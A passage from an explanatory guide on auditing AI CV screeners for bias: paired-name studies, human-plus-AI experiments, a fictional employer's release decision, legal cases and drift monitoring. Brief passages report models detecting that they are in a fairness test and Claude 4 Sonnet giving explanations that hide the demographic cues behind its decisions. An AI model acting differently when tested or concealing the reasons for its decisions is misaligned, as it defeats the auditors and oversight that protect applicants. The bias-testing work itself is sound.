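GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of these results survived a correction for the number of models. The other four showed no significant gap. Here are five of the 14:

| Model | Release date in the study | Only the white-named version accepted | Only the Black-named version accepted | Gap in points |
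|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.1 in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.6 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.6 in favour of Black names |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of 12 later models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align newer models caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. The study does show that an employer cannot assume a new model has the same bias as the old one. A screener that favours Black applicants or women because of their names also treats people differently.

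Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found less bias. They made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated each case from one to five, gave a yes or no, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage that an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid.

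A result like this is reassuring only if the test could have found a gap. To check this, the researchers added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and ran their analysis on them. The analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not clearly distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. With extra data, the researchers ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one in the charity study, but they could not do so for loans or patients.

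The employer can run the same check by subtracting two points from the score of every CV with a Black woman's name and seeing whether its analysis finds the penalty. This tests the analysis, but not whether the screener responds to the names.

The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order in which the test listed candidates. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although they could not determine which was truly larger. In a test that always listed white candidates first, this advantage could have been mistaken for racial bias.

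Keita and colleagues found a more consistent gap, this time in pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Telling the models to consider only the name widened the gap in eight of the ten.

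The versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns, however. The male CVs also had words such as "decisive", and the female ones words such as "empathetic". To separate these effects, the researchers took 300 CVs and combined male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording. For four models in the role of ordinary recruiter, the male advantage split as follows:

| Model | From name, title and pronouns | From wording | Total |
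|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

In the expert role, wording again raised the estimate for all four models, but the name, title and pronouns raised it only for Llama. The two causes raise different legal questions. A higher salary for "Mr" with the same CV is different treatment, while a higher salary for anyone who writes "decisive" is one rule for everybody that could still disadvantage women if they describe themselves that way less often. The employer would have to examine its real applications to find out whether they do.

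Young and Matthews tested 17 models on written cases of patients in pain. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. In their smaller study, the results for opioid decisions were inconclusive because they were too imprecise to rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

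### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the cues they use to signal who the person is. GPT-4o-mini invited women to interview more often than men in the study by Gao and colleagues, but gave men higher salaries in the study by Keita and colleagues. When only the name, title and pronouns changed, men had no salary advantage, so the gap came from other differences in wording.

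The type of output probably matters too. DeepSeek models also favoured women for interviews, yet gave men higher salaries when acting as ordinary recruiters, even with the same wording. Their salary estimates may partly reflect what employers pay, and so reproduce existing pay gaps. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek.

The difference between Gao and colleagues' results and Vohra and Ravikiran's is harder to explain. Both tests of yes-or-no hiring decisions could detect a gap of about half a point, so sample size is not the main reason. But Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring with only 12 base CVs. If few of these were borderline, there would have been few decisions that a name could change.

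Adding realistic details to a test can also reveal a gap. Karvonen and Marks gave models short instructions that included a warning against bias, and found gaps of less than two points in four open models. When they added a company's name, location and text from its careers page, the gap for one Mistral model rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female candidates, even after the researchers removed the company's statements about diversity.

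Three leading commercial models showed a racial gap when they had to answer yes or no immediately. The gap disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A tester could not have predicted how these details would interact, so the employer has to test its screener with the exact instructions and job texts it uses.

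Paired tests can reveal bias that reading a model's explanations would miss. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. A recruiter who read only one version of the CV would have seen a plausible reason for the decision and no sign of bias.

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and then asked about the purpose of the request. Given a list of possible answers, the models always chose a fairness test. When they answered in their own words, they described a fairness test 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the four applications also differed in quality, and to zero when the model saw only one application.

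This does not prove that the models hid a preference. They ranked otherwise identical applications equally whether the difference was race or a hobby, and the instructions allowed ties. The multiple-choice question was also misleading, because the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of lists that contained no racial contrast. Submitting one version at a time is still an easy precaution, and it is the most realistic test because the employer's screener scores each application separately.

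### Minimum requirements for a credible paired test

The fictional employer could meet a reasonable minimum standard as follows:

1. **Set a strict tolerance in advance.** The two CVs are identical, so no job requirement can explain a gap between them. The employer might allow one percentage point rather than the five it allows for selection rates. If 6% of pairs get different decisions, detecting a one-point gap takes about 4,700 pairs, and the employer has 10,000 CVs to draw on.
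2. **Test the real system.** Submit the cases through the same route as real applications, with the same software version, instructions, job texts and cut-off. Mark them so that recruiters do not call people who do not exist.
3. **Choose varied base CVs.** Include every type of job and many CVs that score between 65 and 75. Add some pairs that differ in qualifications, to check that the screener notices what it should.
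4. **Use several cues.** Give each group dozens of names, and run a separate test with another cue, such as a club or college. Check that people or models associate the cues with the intended groups.
5. **Balance the design.** Put names from every group on every CV, and keep all other wording the same unless the test is about wording.
6. **Measure the noise.** Submit several hundred CVs twice without any change, and compare the share of changed decisions with the share after a change of name.
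7. **Plant a gap.** Add a disparity the size of the tolerance to a copy of the results, and check that the analysis detects it.
8. **Report the counts.** Publish b, c, the total number of pairs and the interval for the gap, corrected for the number of groups. State whether the result is within tolerance, outside it or inconclusive.
9. **Keep the cases.** Store the CVs, names and instructions securely so that the team can rerun the test after every update.

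## Deciding on release and letting outsiders check

An applicant's chances depend on the recruiters as well as the screening software, so the team should test the two together before deciding whether the employer can rely on the software.

### Testing the recruiters along with the software

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs with a simulated AI's help. In each round, a participant read five CVs for one of 16 occupations and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore chose two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted how often the two were white.

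Each participant did one round without recommendations, then three rounds in random order with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias either matched the average preferences of three real language models or reversed them. The researchers excluded faulty rounds, leaving 1,526.

| What the AI recommended | Chance of choosing two white candidates, high-paid jobs | The same, low-paid jobs |
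|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants favoured white candidates at about the same rate as the AI did. Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its influence. In high-paid jobs, even those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to choose two white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, which seemed to make them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

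The experiment may overstate how far professional recruiters would follow a screener. The participants were online volunteers with little time, and following the AI did not lead them to worse choices because the main candidates were equally good. Small biases matter most, though, when candidates are nearly equal. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes from the experiment that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. The American health programme supports this conclusion, since its doctors corrected only a little of the software's bias. But on the real recruitment platform described earlier, recruiters who deliberated more produced fairer lists, so the employer has to test its own process.

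The team can run this test on old applications, so that nobody loses a job because of it. Recruiters would judge some applications without a score, some with the real score and some with a score the team has randomly raised or lowered by ten points. If the altered scores change many decisions, the recruiters are not an independent check.

The employer's recruiters currently see only the shortlist, so they cannot reconsider anyone the screener wrongly rejects. Even if they saw every application, they would have to overrule the screener often to narrow the gap in true positive rates between Black women and white women much. If they shortlisted a fifth of the qualified Black women and a fifth of the qualified white women it rejected, the gap would fall only from 22 points to about 18.

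### Tracing the gap to its cause

To find out why the screener shortlists so few Black women, the team asks the provider to rerun last year's applications, changing one thing at a time. Suppose this gives the following selection rates:

| Change | Black women | White women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| White women's names on Black women's CVs | 20% | – | – |
| Parsing errors corrected by hand | 22% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
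| Deduction for career gaps removed | 26% | 31% | 34.5% |
| Both corrections | 28.5% | 31.5% | 35% |
| Cut-off lowered from 70 to 65 | 29% | 41% | 46% |

The names make no difference. The parser misreads some dates, which hurts Black women more than the others. The largest cause is that the score deducts points for time out of work. Correcting both faults helps slightly more than the separate results would suggest, because some applicants reach 70 only when the provider makes both corrections.

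Lowering the cut-off would put more Black women on the shortlist, but it would widen the gap between them and white women from 10 points to 12. The impact ratio would improve slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71. The cut-off is therefore not the main cause of the gap, and changing it would leave the faulty scores in place.

Even with both corrections, Black women's rate is 6.5 points below Black men's, so the team has to keep looking for the cause. The screener may give higher scores to wording that men use more often, or to CVs written by its own language model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* measured a bias of 67% to 82% against human-written CVs across major models, with the largest disadvantages in business fields such as sales and accounting. The team can test for the second possibility by having the model rewrite a sample of CVs without changing the facts, then scoring both versions.

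Rerunning the system with one input changed shows the effect of that change, but other inputs may contain the same information. For example, a score that also counts total years of employment may still penalise career gaps after the provider removes the explicit deduction for them.

### When a gap can be justified

Knowing the cause also lets the team ask whether the employer has a good reason for it. Under American law, an employer can defend a practice that burdens a group by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its need with less harm to the group. The EU test of appropriate and necessary means raises similar questions.

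To defend the deduction, the employer would need evidence that people with career gaps do the job less well. Removing the deduction would add 60 Black women and 40 white women to the shortlist. Suppose expert readers judge 58 of these 100 women to be qualified, compared with 60% of the women already on the shortlist. The deduction would then do almost nothing to identify better candidates. With only 100 people, the true share could be between 48% and 67%, so a small loss of quality is possible, but the employer would still struggle to show that the deduction is necessary.

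Requiring a forklift certificate is easier to defend, but only for jobs that involve driving a forklift. Even then, the employer could accept applicants who are willing to get the certificate before they start.

The employer should look for such alternatives itself, since applicants cannot see enough of the software to propose them. A fairer version can be nearly as accurate, as Obermeyer and colleagues found with their three health models. A provider can train several versions of a screener and compare their accuracy and the gaps between groups.

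### Release, restrict, fix or abandon

The team can then choose among four courses of action:

| Choice | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Release | The main groups are within tolerance, tests for small groups found no serious fault, and human reviewers do not widen the gaps |
| Restrict | The fault affects only some uses, or an inconclusive result leaves open the possibility of serious harm |
| Fix and retest | The team knows the cause, and the provider can correct it |
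| Abandon | The system predicts the wrong thing, nobody can find the cause, or corrected versions keep failing |

The fictional employer already uses its screener, so "release" would mean continuing to use it as before. The employer can't justify that, because the gap between Black women and white women is outside tolerance and the main cause has no good defence. The provider can correct both known faults, so the employer should have them fixed, retest the screener, and restrict its use in the meantime.

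Under the restriction the team promised before it saw the results, recruiters read every application without the score. At four minutes each, 10,000 applications a year would take about 670 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Recruiters can be biased too, so the team should also compare their selection rates by group.

Removing an unjustified deduction for everybody is slower than adding points to Black women's scores or giving them a lower cut-off, but it avoids treating applicants differently because of their sex and ethnicity. American law expressly forbids using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests.

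### The decision record

The team should write down its decision so that somebody who took no part in it can check the reasoning. For the employer, one page is enough:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | CV screener, current version, all jobs, cut-off of 70 |
| Evidence | 10,000 applications from last year, 800 of them also read by experts; paired tests; test with recruiters |
| Tolerance | Five percentage points, set before the results |
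| Outside tolerance | Black women and white women: 10 points (7.1 to 12.9). Black women and Black men: 14 points (10.2 to 17.8) |
| Within tolerance | Women and men: 2.8 points (1.0 to 4.6) |
| Inconclusive | Applicants aged 50 or over: 7 points (4.0 to 10.0), above the limit last year. Black women in one type of job: 10 points (−2 to 18), only 60 applicants. Users of assistive software: about 50 people, paired cases only |
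| Causes | Career-gap deduction and parsing errors. Part of the gap with Black men is unexplained |
| Justification | None found for the deduction |
| Decision | Recruiters read all applications without the score while the provider corrects both faults |
| Condition for ending the restriction | The corrected version passes a test on new applications |
| Responsibility | Name of the senior manager, date of the next review, and any objections from staff or the people consulted |

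The record should list groups with inconclusive results on their own line, because a reader who sees only the failures may assume every other group passed. It should also link to the exact data, software version and calculations so that a reviewer can repeat the test.

### Why a fix needs fresh data

A corrected screener will usually look better on last year's applications than on new ones, because the provider chose the corrections that worked best on last year's. Suppose the provider tries ten versions, all with a true gap of six points, and each measured gap has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 3.7 points, by luck alone. Versions tested on the same applicants share much of their error, so the effect would be smaller, but a provider that picks the best result will still tend to underestimate the gap.

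The provider might also fix the system only for the CVs that failed. For example, if it changes the parser to read the date formats in those CVs, other unusual formats may still cause errors. The employer should therefore keep some test cases that the provider never sees.

New applications are even better. The screener can score them in the background while the recruiters read them without seeing the scores. This also gives the team the recruiters' opinion of people the screener would have rejected. Suppose that after a year the corrected version would have shortlisted 28% of 1,000 Black women and 31.5% of 4,000 white women. The gap is 3.5 points, but its interval runs from 0.4 to 6.6, so the result is inconclusive.

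The provider may be able to settle this with results from other customers that use the same settings. If the same rates held for 5,000 Black women and 20,000 white women, the interval would be 2.1 to 4.9 points, just within tolerance. The comparison with Black men might still be unsettled. If 34.5% of 5,000 Black men reached the shortlist, the gap would be 6.5 points, with an interval of 4.7 to 8.3, and the restriction should stay.

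The retest must cover the other groups too, because a change that helps one group can harm another. For example, if the employer has a fixed number of shortlist places, each person who gains one displaces somebody else.

### New York's audits and their enforcement

An outside check can counter the employer's conflict of interest, but only if somebody makes sure it happens.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their yearly bias audits but does not set a pass mark. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The audit ran from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

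DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors examined 32 companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. The violations are unproven, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

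Part of the problem, according to the comptroller's summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), was that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and applicants often did not know a tool had screened them. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of the employers that ignore the law. It would do better to ask a sample of employers which software they use and check their answers against suppliers' customer lists. The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them.

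Publishing the ratio is still useful because applicants, journalists and rival suppliers can then ask questions that the employer might never ask itself. But when an employer has published no audit, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it uses no covered tool, thinks the law doesn't apply or is breaking the law.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence it would not publish. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and three other named plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, a 2026 report in which the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 relays Reuters, Workday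 disputes this and the judge has rejected claims of intentional discrimination. The case therefore rests on disparate impact.

Judge Rita Lin had earlier accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Any provider may therefore face a claim even if its customers formally make the decisions.

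On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on Workday's attempt to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, summarise four parts of the order:

- Claims under California's anti-discrimination law can proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.
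- A disability claim can proceed. It alleges that such tools can screen people out using proxies for illness, such as medical leave.
- Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against an Asian American applicant, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.
- Lin also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same procedures in its own hiring.

The disability claim concerns the same sort of feature as the fictional employer's career-gap deduction. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, lists gaps in employment history among the alleged proxies. It also quotes Workday's reply that the claims are false, that its technology looks only at job qualifications, and that the company rigorously tests its products. In the order, the court decided which allegations the plaintiffs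 may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated.

In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked to pursue the case as a class action. Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the existing group of age claimants. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

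The November filings show how hard bias is to measure after the fact. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case do not include it. Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weak evidence either way. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications through it in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applicants would report rejection or silence even if the software were fair. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after the employers turned the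 feature on. This would require the missing age data and a log of each employer's settings.

Mobley sued in February 2023, and nearly four years later the parties still disagree about whether the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Litigation can hold a company responsible for past harm, but it is too slow to replace testing before release.

### The draft European standard on bias

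An official standard could give auditors and companies a common way to test for bias. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one, prEN 18283. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards institute DIN, describes its scope as concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. This includes bias in the data used to build or assess a system, and bias from choices in designing the algorithm.

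The bias standard was still a draft in late 2026, and DIN lists an English version dated November. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that drafts go through a public enquiry. Any interested party in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards organisation. The standards bodies then resolve the comments before final approval. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* notes that the enquiry for the quality management standard closed at the beginning of 2026. That standard was published in October. If the bias standard takes as long after its own enquiry, providers may get it only shortly before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

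People disagree about whether standards bodies should settle such matters at all. *Standardised bias?* examines the role and limits of these bodies, and points out that Article 10 sets out principles but leaves much of the technical detail to them. One good reason for this is that legislators cannot write a sampling method for every kind of product, and another is that a common method would let customers compare suppliers.

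The objection is that some of the detail involves value judgements. Deciding which groups to compare, or how many wrongly rejected people to tolerate, means deciding how much weight to give different people's interests. Standards bodies work by consensus among experts whom voters cannot remove, yet a system that meets their standards is legally presumed to comply. The public enquiry helps, but rejected applicants rarely have the time or expertise to comment on a technical draft.

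The published scope partly supports this objection. It includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so companies have at least some say in defining the problem. But the word "includes" allows for other kinds of bias, and the law still limits what a company may accept.

Standards bodies could sensibly specify how to calculate a gap, report its uncertainty and document the test. Legislators, courts and regulators should decide which gaps are unlawful. Until a standard is available, the employer can use its contract to ask the provider to report uncertainty intervals, group sizes and inconclusive results.

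## Monitoring for bias after release

The restriction on the employer's screener ends when a corrected version passes a test on new applications. Suppose the provider finds the remaining causes of the gap, the new version shortlists 30% of Black women and 30% of white women, and the employer starts using the scores again. The test covered only one version of the software, one year's applicants and one set of jobs, and any of these may change within months. A change after release in the people, the data or the system that alters the results is called drift.

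### How a fair system can become unfair

Bias test results for a CV screener can stop being reliable when the applicants change, even if the software stays the same. If a local factory closes and 300 of its workers apply, many will have spent 25 years in one job, and the test may have included few CVs like theirs. The same problem arises when an employer tests the screener on office jobs and then uses it to hire drivers, because it has no evidence about how the screener treats drivers.

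The software can also change without the employer noticing. A provider may replace the language model inside the screener to cut costs, and the new model may have different biases. Gao and colleagues found that biases differed between models in their paired tests.

Sometimes the employer causes the drift. Suppose it receives too many applications and raises the cut-off from 70 to 80. Even if nobody's score changes, selection rates of 30% for men and 28% for women might fall to 15% and 10% if fewer women have very high scores. The gap would then grow from two percentage points to five, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.93 to 0.67.

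Recruiters change their habits too. In the first weeks they may read every CV carefully and often disagree with the screener. After a year of mostly sensible scores, they may only glance at each CV and so miss errors they would once have corrected.

Drift can also worsen when a provider trains a system on its own results. Suppose the provider retrains the screener every year on the people its customers hired. If the screener underrates applicants with career gaps, few of them get interviews or jobs, so the next version may rate career gaps even lower. PredPol's patrols distorted its arrest data in a similar way. Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants weakens this feedback loop.

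### Designing the monitor

The team should design the monitor before release, so that nobody can choose a convenient comparison after a bad month. The employer's plan might look like this:

| Decision | The employer's choice |
|---|---|
| What to log | Date, job, software version, cut-off, parsing errors, score, shortlist decision and recruiter's decision for each application |
| Which groups | The four groups by sex and ethnicity, and applicants aged 50 or over |
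| Which window | One month, with a running total across months |
| Which reference | The rates in the test that the screener passed |
| What triggers an alarm | A running total above its limit, a doubling of parsing errors, or a cluster of similar complaints |
| Who acts | An analyst investigates, and the senior manager who signed the release decides |
| How fast | The analyst reports within five working days; if the cause is still unknown, recruiters read applications without the score |

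The team should record the software version and cut-off, because without them it cannot tell whether a fall in the selection rate followed an update. The employer should store ethnicity data separately from the applications and record why the data is strictly necessary for monitoring, as Article 4a requires.

The team should compare each month's shortlisting rates with a fixed reference. If it compared them only with the previous month's, a group's rate could fall by one point a month, from 30% to 18% in a year, without any single drop causing alarm. But a fixed reference can mislead when every group's rate falls, for example because applications have doubled and the shortlist has not. The team should therefore also check the gap between groups in the same month.

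An alarm is only a reason to investigate. The analyst should first check for missing or duplicated records, then see whether the mix of jobs has changed. Rescoring the same 500 stored CVs every month also helps. If their scores have not changed, the software probably hasn't either, and the cause is more likely to be the applicants, the jobs or the employer's settings.

### Early and late signals

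| Signal | When the employer has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | The same day | They cannot show whether the rejected people were qualified |
| Missing data and parsing errors | The same day | They reveal only faults that the software records |
| Recruiters' overrides | Within days or weeks | Recruiters may be biased, or may have stopped checking |
| Complaints | At any time | Most applicants never learn why they failed |
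| Scheduled paired tests | Whenever the team runs them | They detect only reactions to the cue that the team changes |
| Job performance | A year or more after hiring | It covers only people who were hired |

Job performance is the closest of these measures to what the employer cares about, but the data arrive too late to protect this year's applicants. The samples are also small. If the employer hires 30 Black women a year, comparing their performance with other employees' would usually detect only gaps of more than 20 percentage points. The employer therefore has to rely mostly on selection rates for early warning.

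Overrides are useful when the team counts them by group. If recruiters overrule the screener on 10% of Black women's applications and 3% of white women's, the team should read a sample of those cases to see whether the recruiters were right. The team should also look into any sudden fall in overrides, which may mean that the screener has improved or that recruiters have stopped checking its decisions.

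A different advantage of paired tests is that changes in the applicants cannot affect them. The employer can rerun its stored pairs every quarter and after each update. If the screener suddenly reacts to names, the cause is the software.

### The trouble with checking every month

About 80 Black women apply each month. Suppose an update cuts their selection rate from 30% to 20%. The standard error of a monthly rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 80), or 5.1 percentage points, so a ten-point fall is about two standard errors. A test at the 5% level would detect the fall slightly less than half the time.

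After a full quarter, there are 240 applicants and the standard error is 3.0 points. The same fall is then about 3.4 standard errors, which is easy to detect, but by then about 24 women have lost a place on the shortlist.

Each monthly check for bias is another opportunity for a false alarm. As with the twelve comparisons earlier, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing five groups each month would mean 60 tests, and the chance would be about 95% if they were all independent. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

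Applying Bonferroni's correction to the twelve tests would keep false alarms rare, but a monthly test would then catch the ten-point fall only about one time in six. Each monthly test ignores the results from earlier months, even though three poor months in a row are much stronger evidence than one. There are two good ways to use those earlier results.

### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far results fall short of what the team expects. Factories have long used such charts to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment. For Black women's places on the shortlist, the formula is:

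new total = max(0, old total + expected number − actual number − allowance)

The employer would use it as follows:

1. Calculate the expected number. With 80 applicants and a reference rate of 30%, it is 24.
2. Choose an allowance, which is a shortfall small enough to ignore. Half the fall that the team wants to detect is a common choice, so here it is five percentage points, or four people.
3. Each month, add the shortfall to the total and subtract the allowance.
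4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero, so that a few good months cannot hide a later problem.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit, here eight people.

Suppose a fault begins in March:

| Month | Shortlisted | Shortfall from 24 | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 26 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| February | 21 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| March | 17 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
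| April | 18 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| May | 16 | 8 | 4 | 9 (alarm) |

A separate monthly test at the 5% level would have raised an alarm only at 15 or fewer, so it would have missed the fault in all three months.

With these settings, the chart would raise a false alarm about once in 18 years and take 2.6 months on average to detect a fall to 20%. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a single month had 13 or fewer would have a similar false-alarm rate, about once in 23 years, but would take four months to detect the same fall. The difference is greater for smaller faults. If the rate fell only to 25%, the chart would take about ten months and the single-month rule about two years.

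These figures apply to a chart for one group. If the employer ran 12 such charts, it should expect a false alarm about every year and a half. The figures also assume that the reference rate is exactly right. If the true rate had been 28.5% all along, false alarms on a single chart would come about every six years. An error of that size could easily occur in a test with 1,000 Black women.

### When an alarm limit does not transfer

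KAISEN, the hospital study by Roy and colleagues, shows how much a chart's reliability can vary. The researchers tracked the equalized odds difference between patients with private insurance and patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes. Each check used 1,200 artificial patients. After 20 checks, they began lowering the disadvantaged group's scores so that the model missed more of their illnesses. They repeated this for 16 diseases in each of three artificial populations, for a total of 48 runs.

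They set the alarm limit as a multiple of how much the gap had varied during the first eight checks:

| Alarm limit, as a multiple of the normal variation | Shifts detected | Average delay, in checks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 |

No single population experienced this trade-off between false alarms and missed shifts. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The population with most of the missed shifts had the most variable gap at the start, so the rule gave it the highest limit, which made a real change harder to detect.

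Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population does not transfer to another. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because their rule recalculated the limit for every run, and it comes from only three artificial populations. The recalculation also makes the result worrying, because even a limit based on a population's own early results gave very uneven protection. Eight checks may be too few to measure normal variation well.

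An employer should therefore set its own limit rather than copy its provider's default. It can run last year's applications through the chart and count the false alarms, then artificially lower one group's rate and see how long the chart takes to signal the drop. It should repeat these tests when its applicants or jobs change substantially.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, proposed a method that limits the chance of any false alarm over the system's whole life. It works like a gambler who suspects the system is unfair and bets imaginary money on its next decisions:

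1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Pair the next Black woman who applies with a randomly chosen white woman. Before looking at their results, choose a stake, such as 0.2.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + stake × (white woman's result − Black woman's result), where 1 means shortlisted and 0 means rejected.
4. Repeat for each new pair. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If only the white woman reaches the shortlist, the gambler's wealth grows by 20%. If only the Black woman does, it shrinks by 20%. Otherwise it stays the same. When both groups have the same selection rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%. The team can therefore check the wealth after every application and stop whenever it likes.

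If the rates are 30% for white women and 20% for Black women, the gambler wins on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of pairs and loses on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. With a stake of 0.2, the gambler's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 240 pairs, or three months. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it using earlier results. The stake can also become negative, which lets the test detect a gap in the other direction.

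The basic version tests whether the gap is exactly zero, so even a harmless gap of one point will eventually trigger an alarm if it lasts. The version with a tolerance subtracts 0.05 from the difference in each pair, so the gambler profits only if the gap exceeds five points. It splits the starting money between two bets, one for each direction, and raises an alarm when either bet has multiplied its money by 40. This version is much slower, because only the five points above the tolerance count towards an alarm when the true gap is ten points. Detecting that gap would take about 1,100 pairs, or nearly 14 months.

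With 12 groups, the employer could keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising each limit in the basic version from 20 to 240. Detecting the ten-point gap would then take about five and a half months instead of three.

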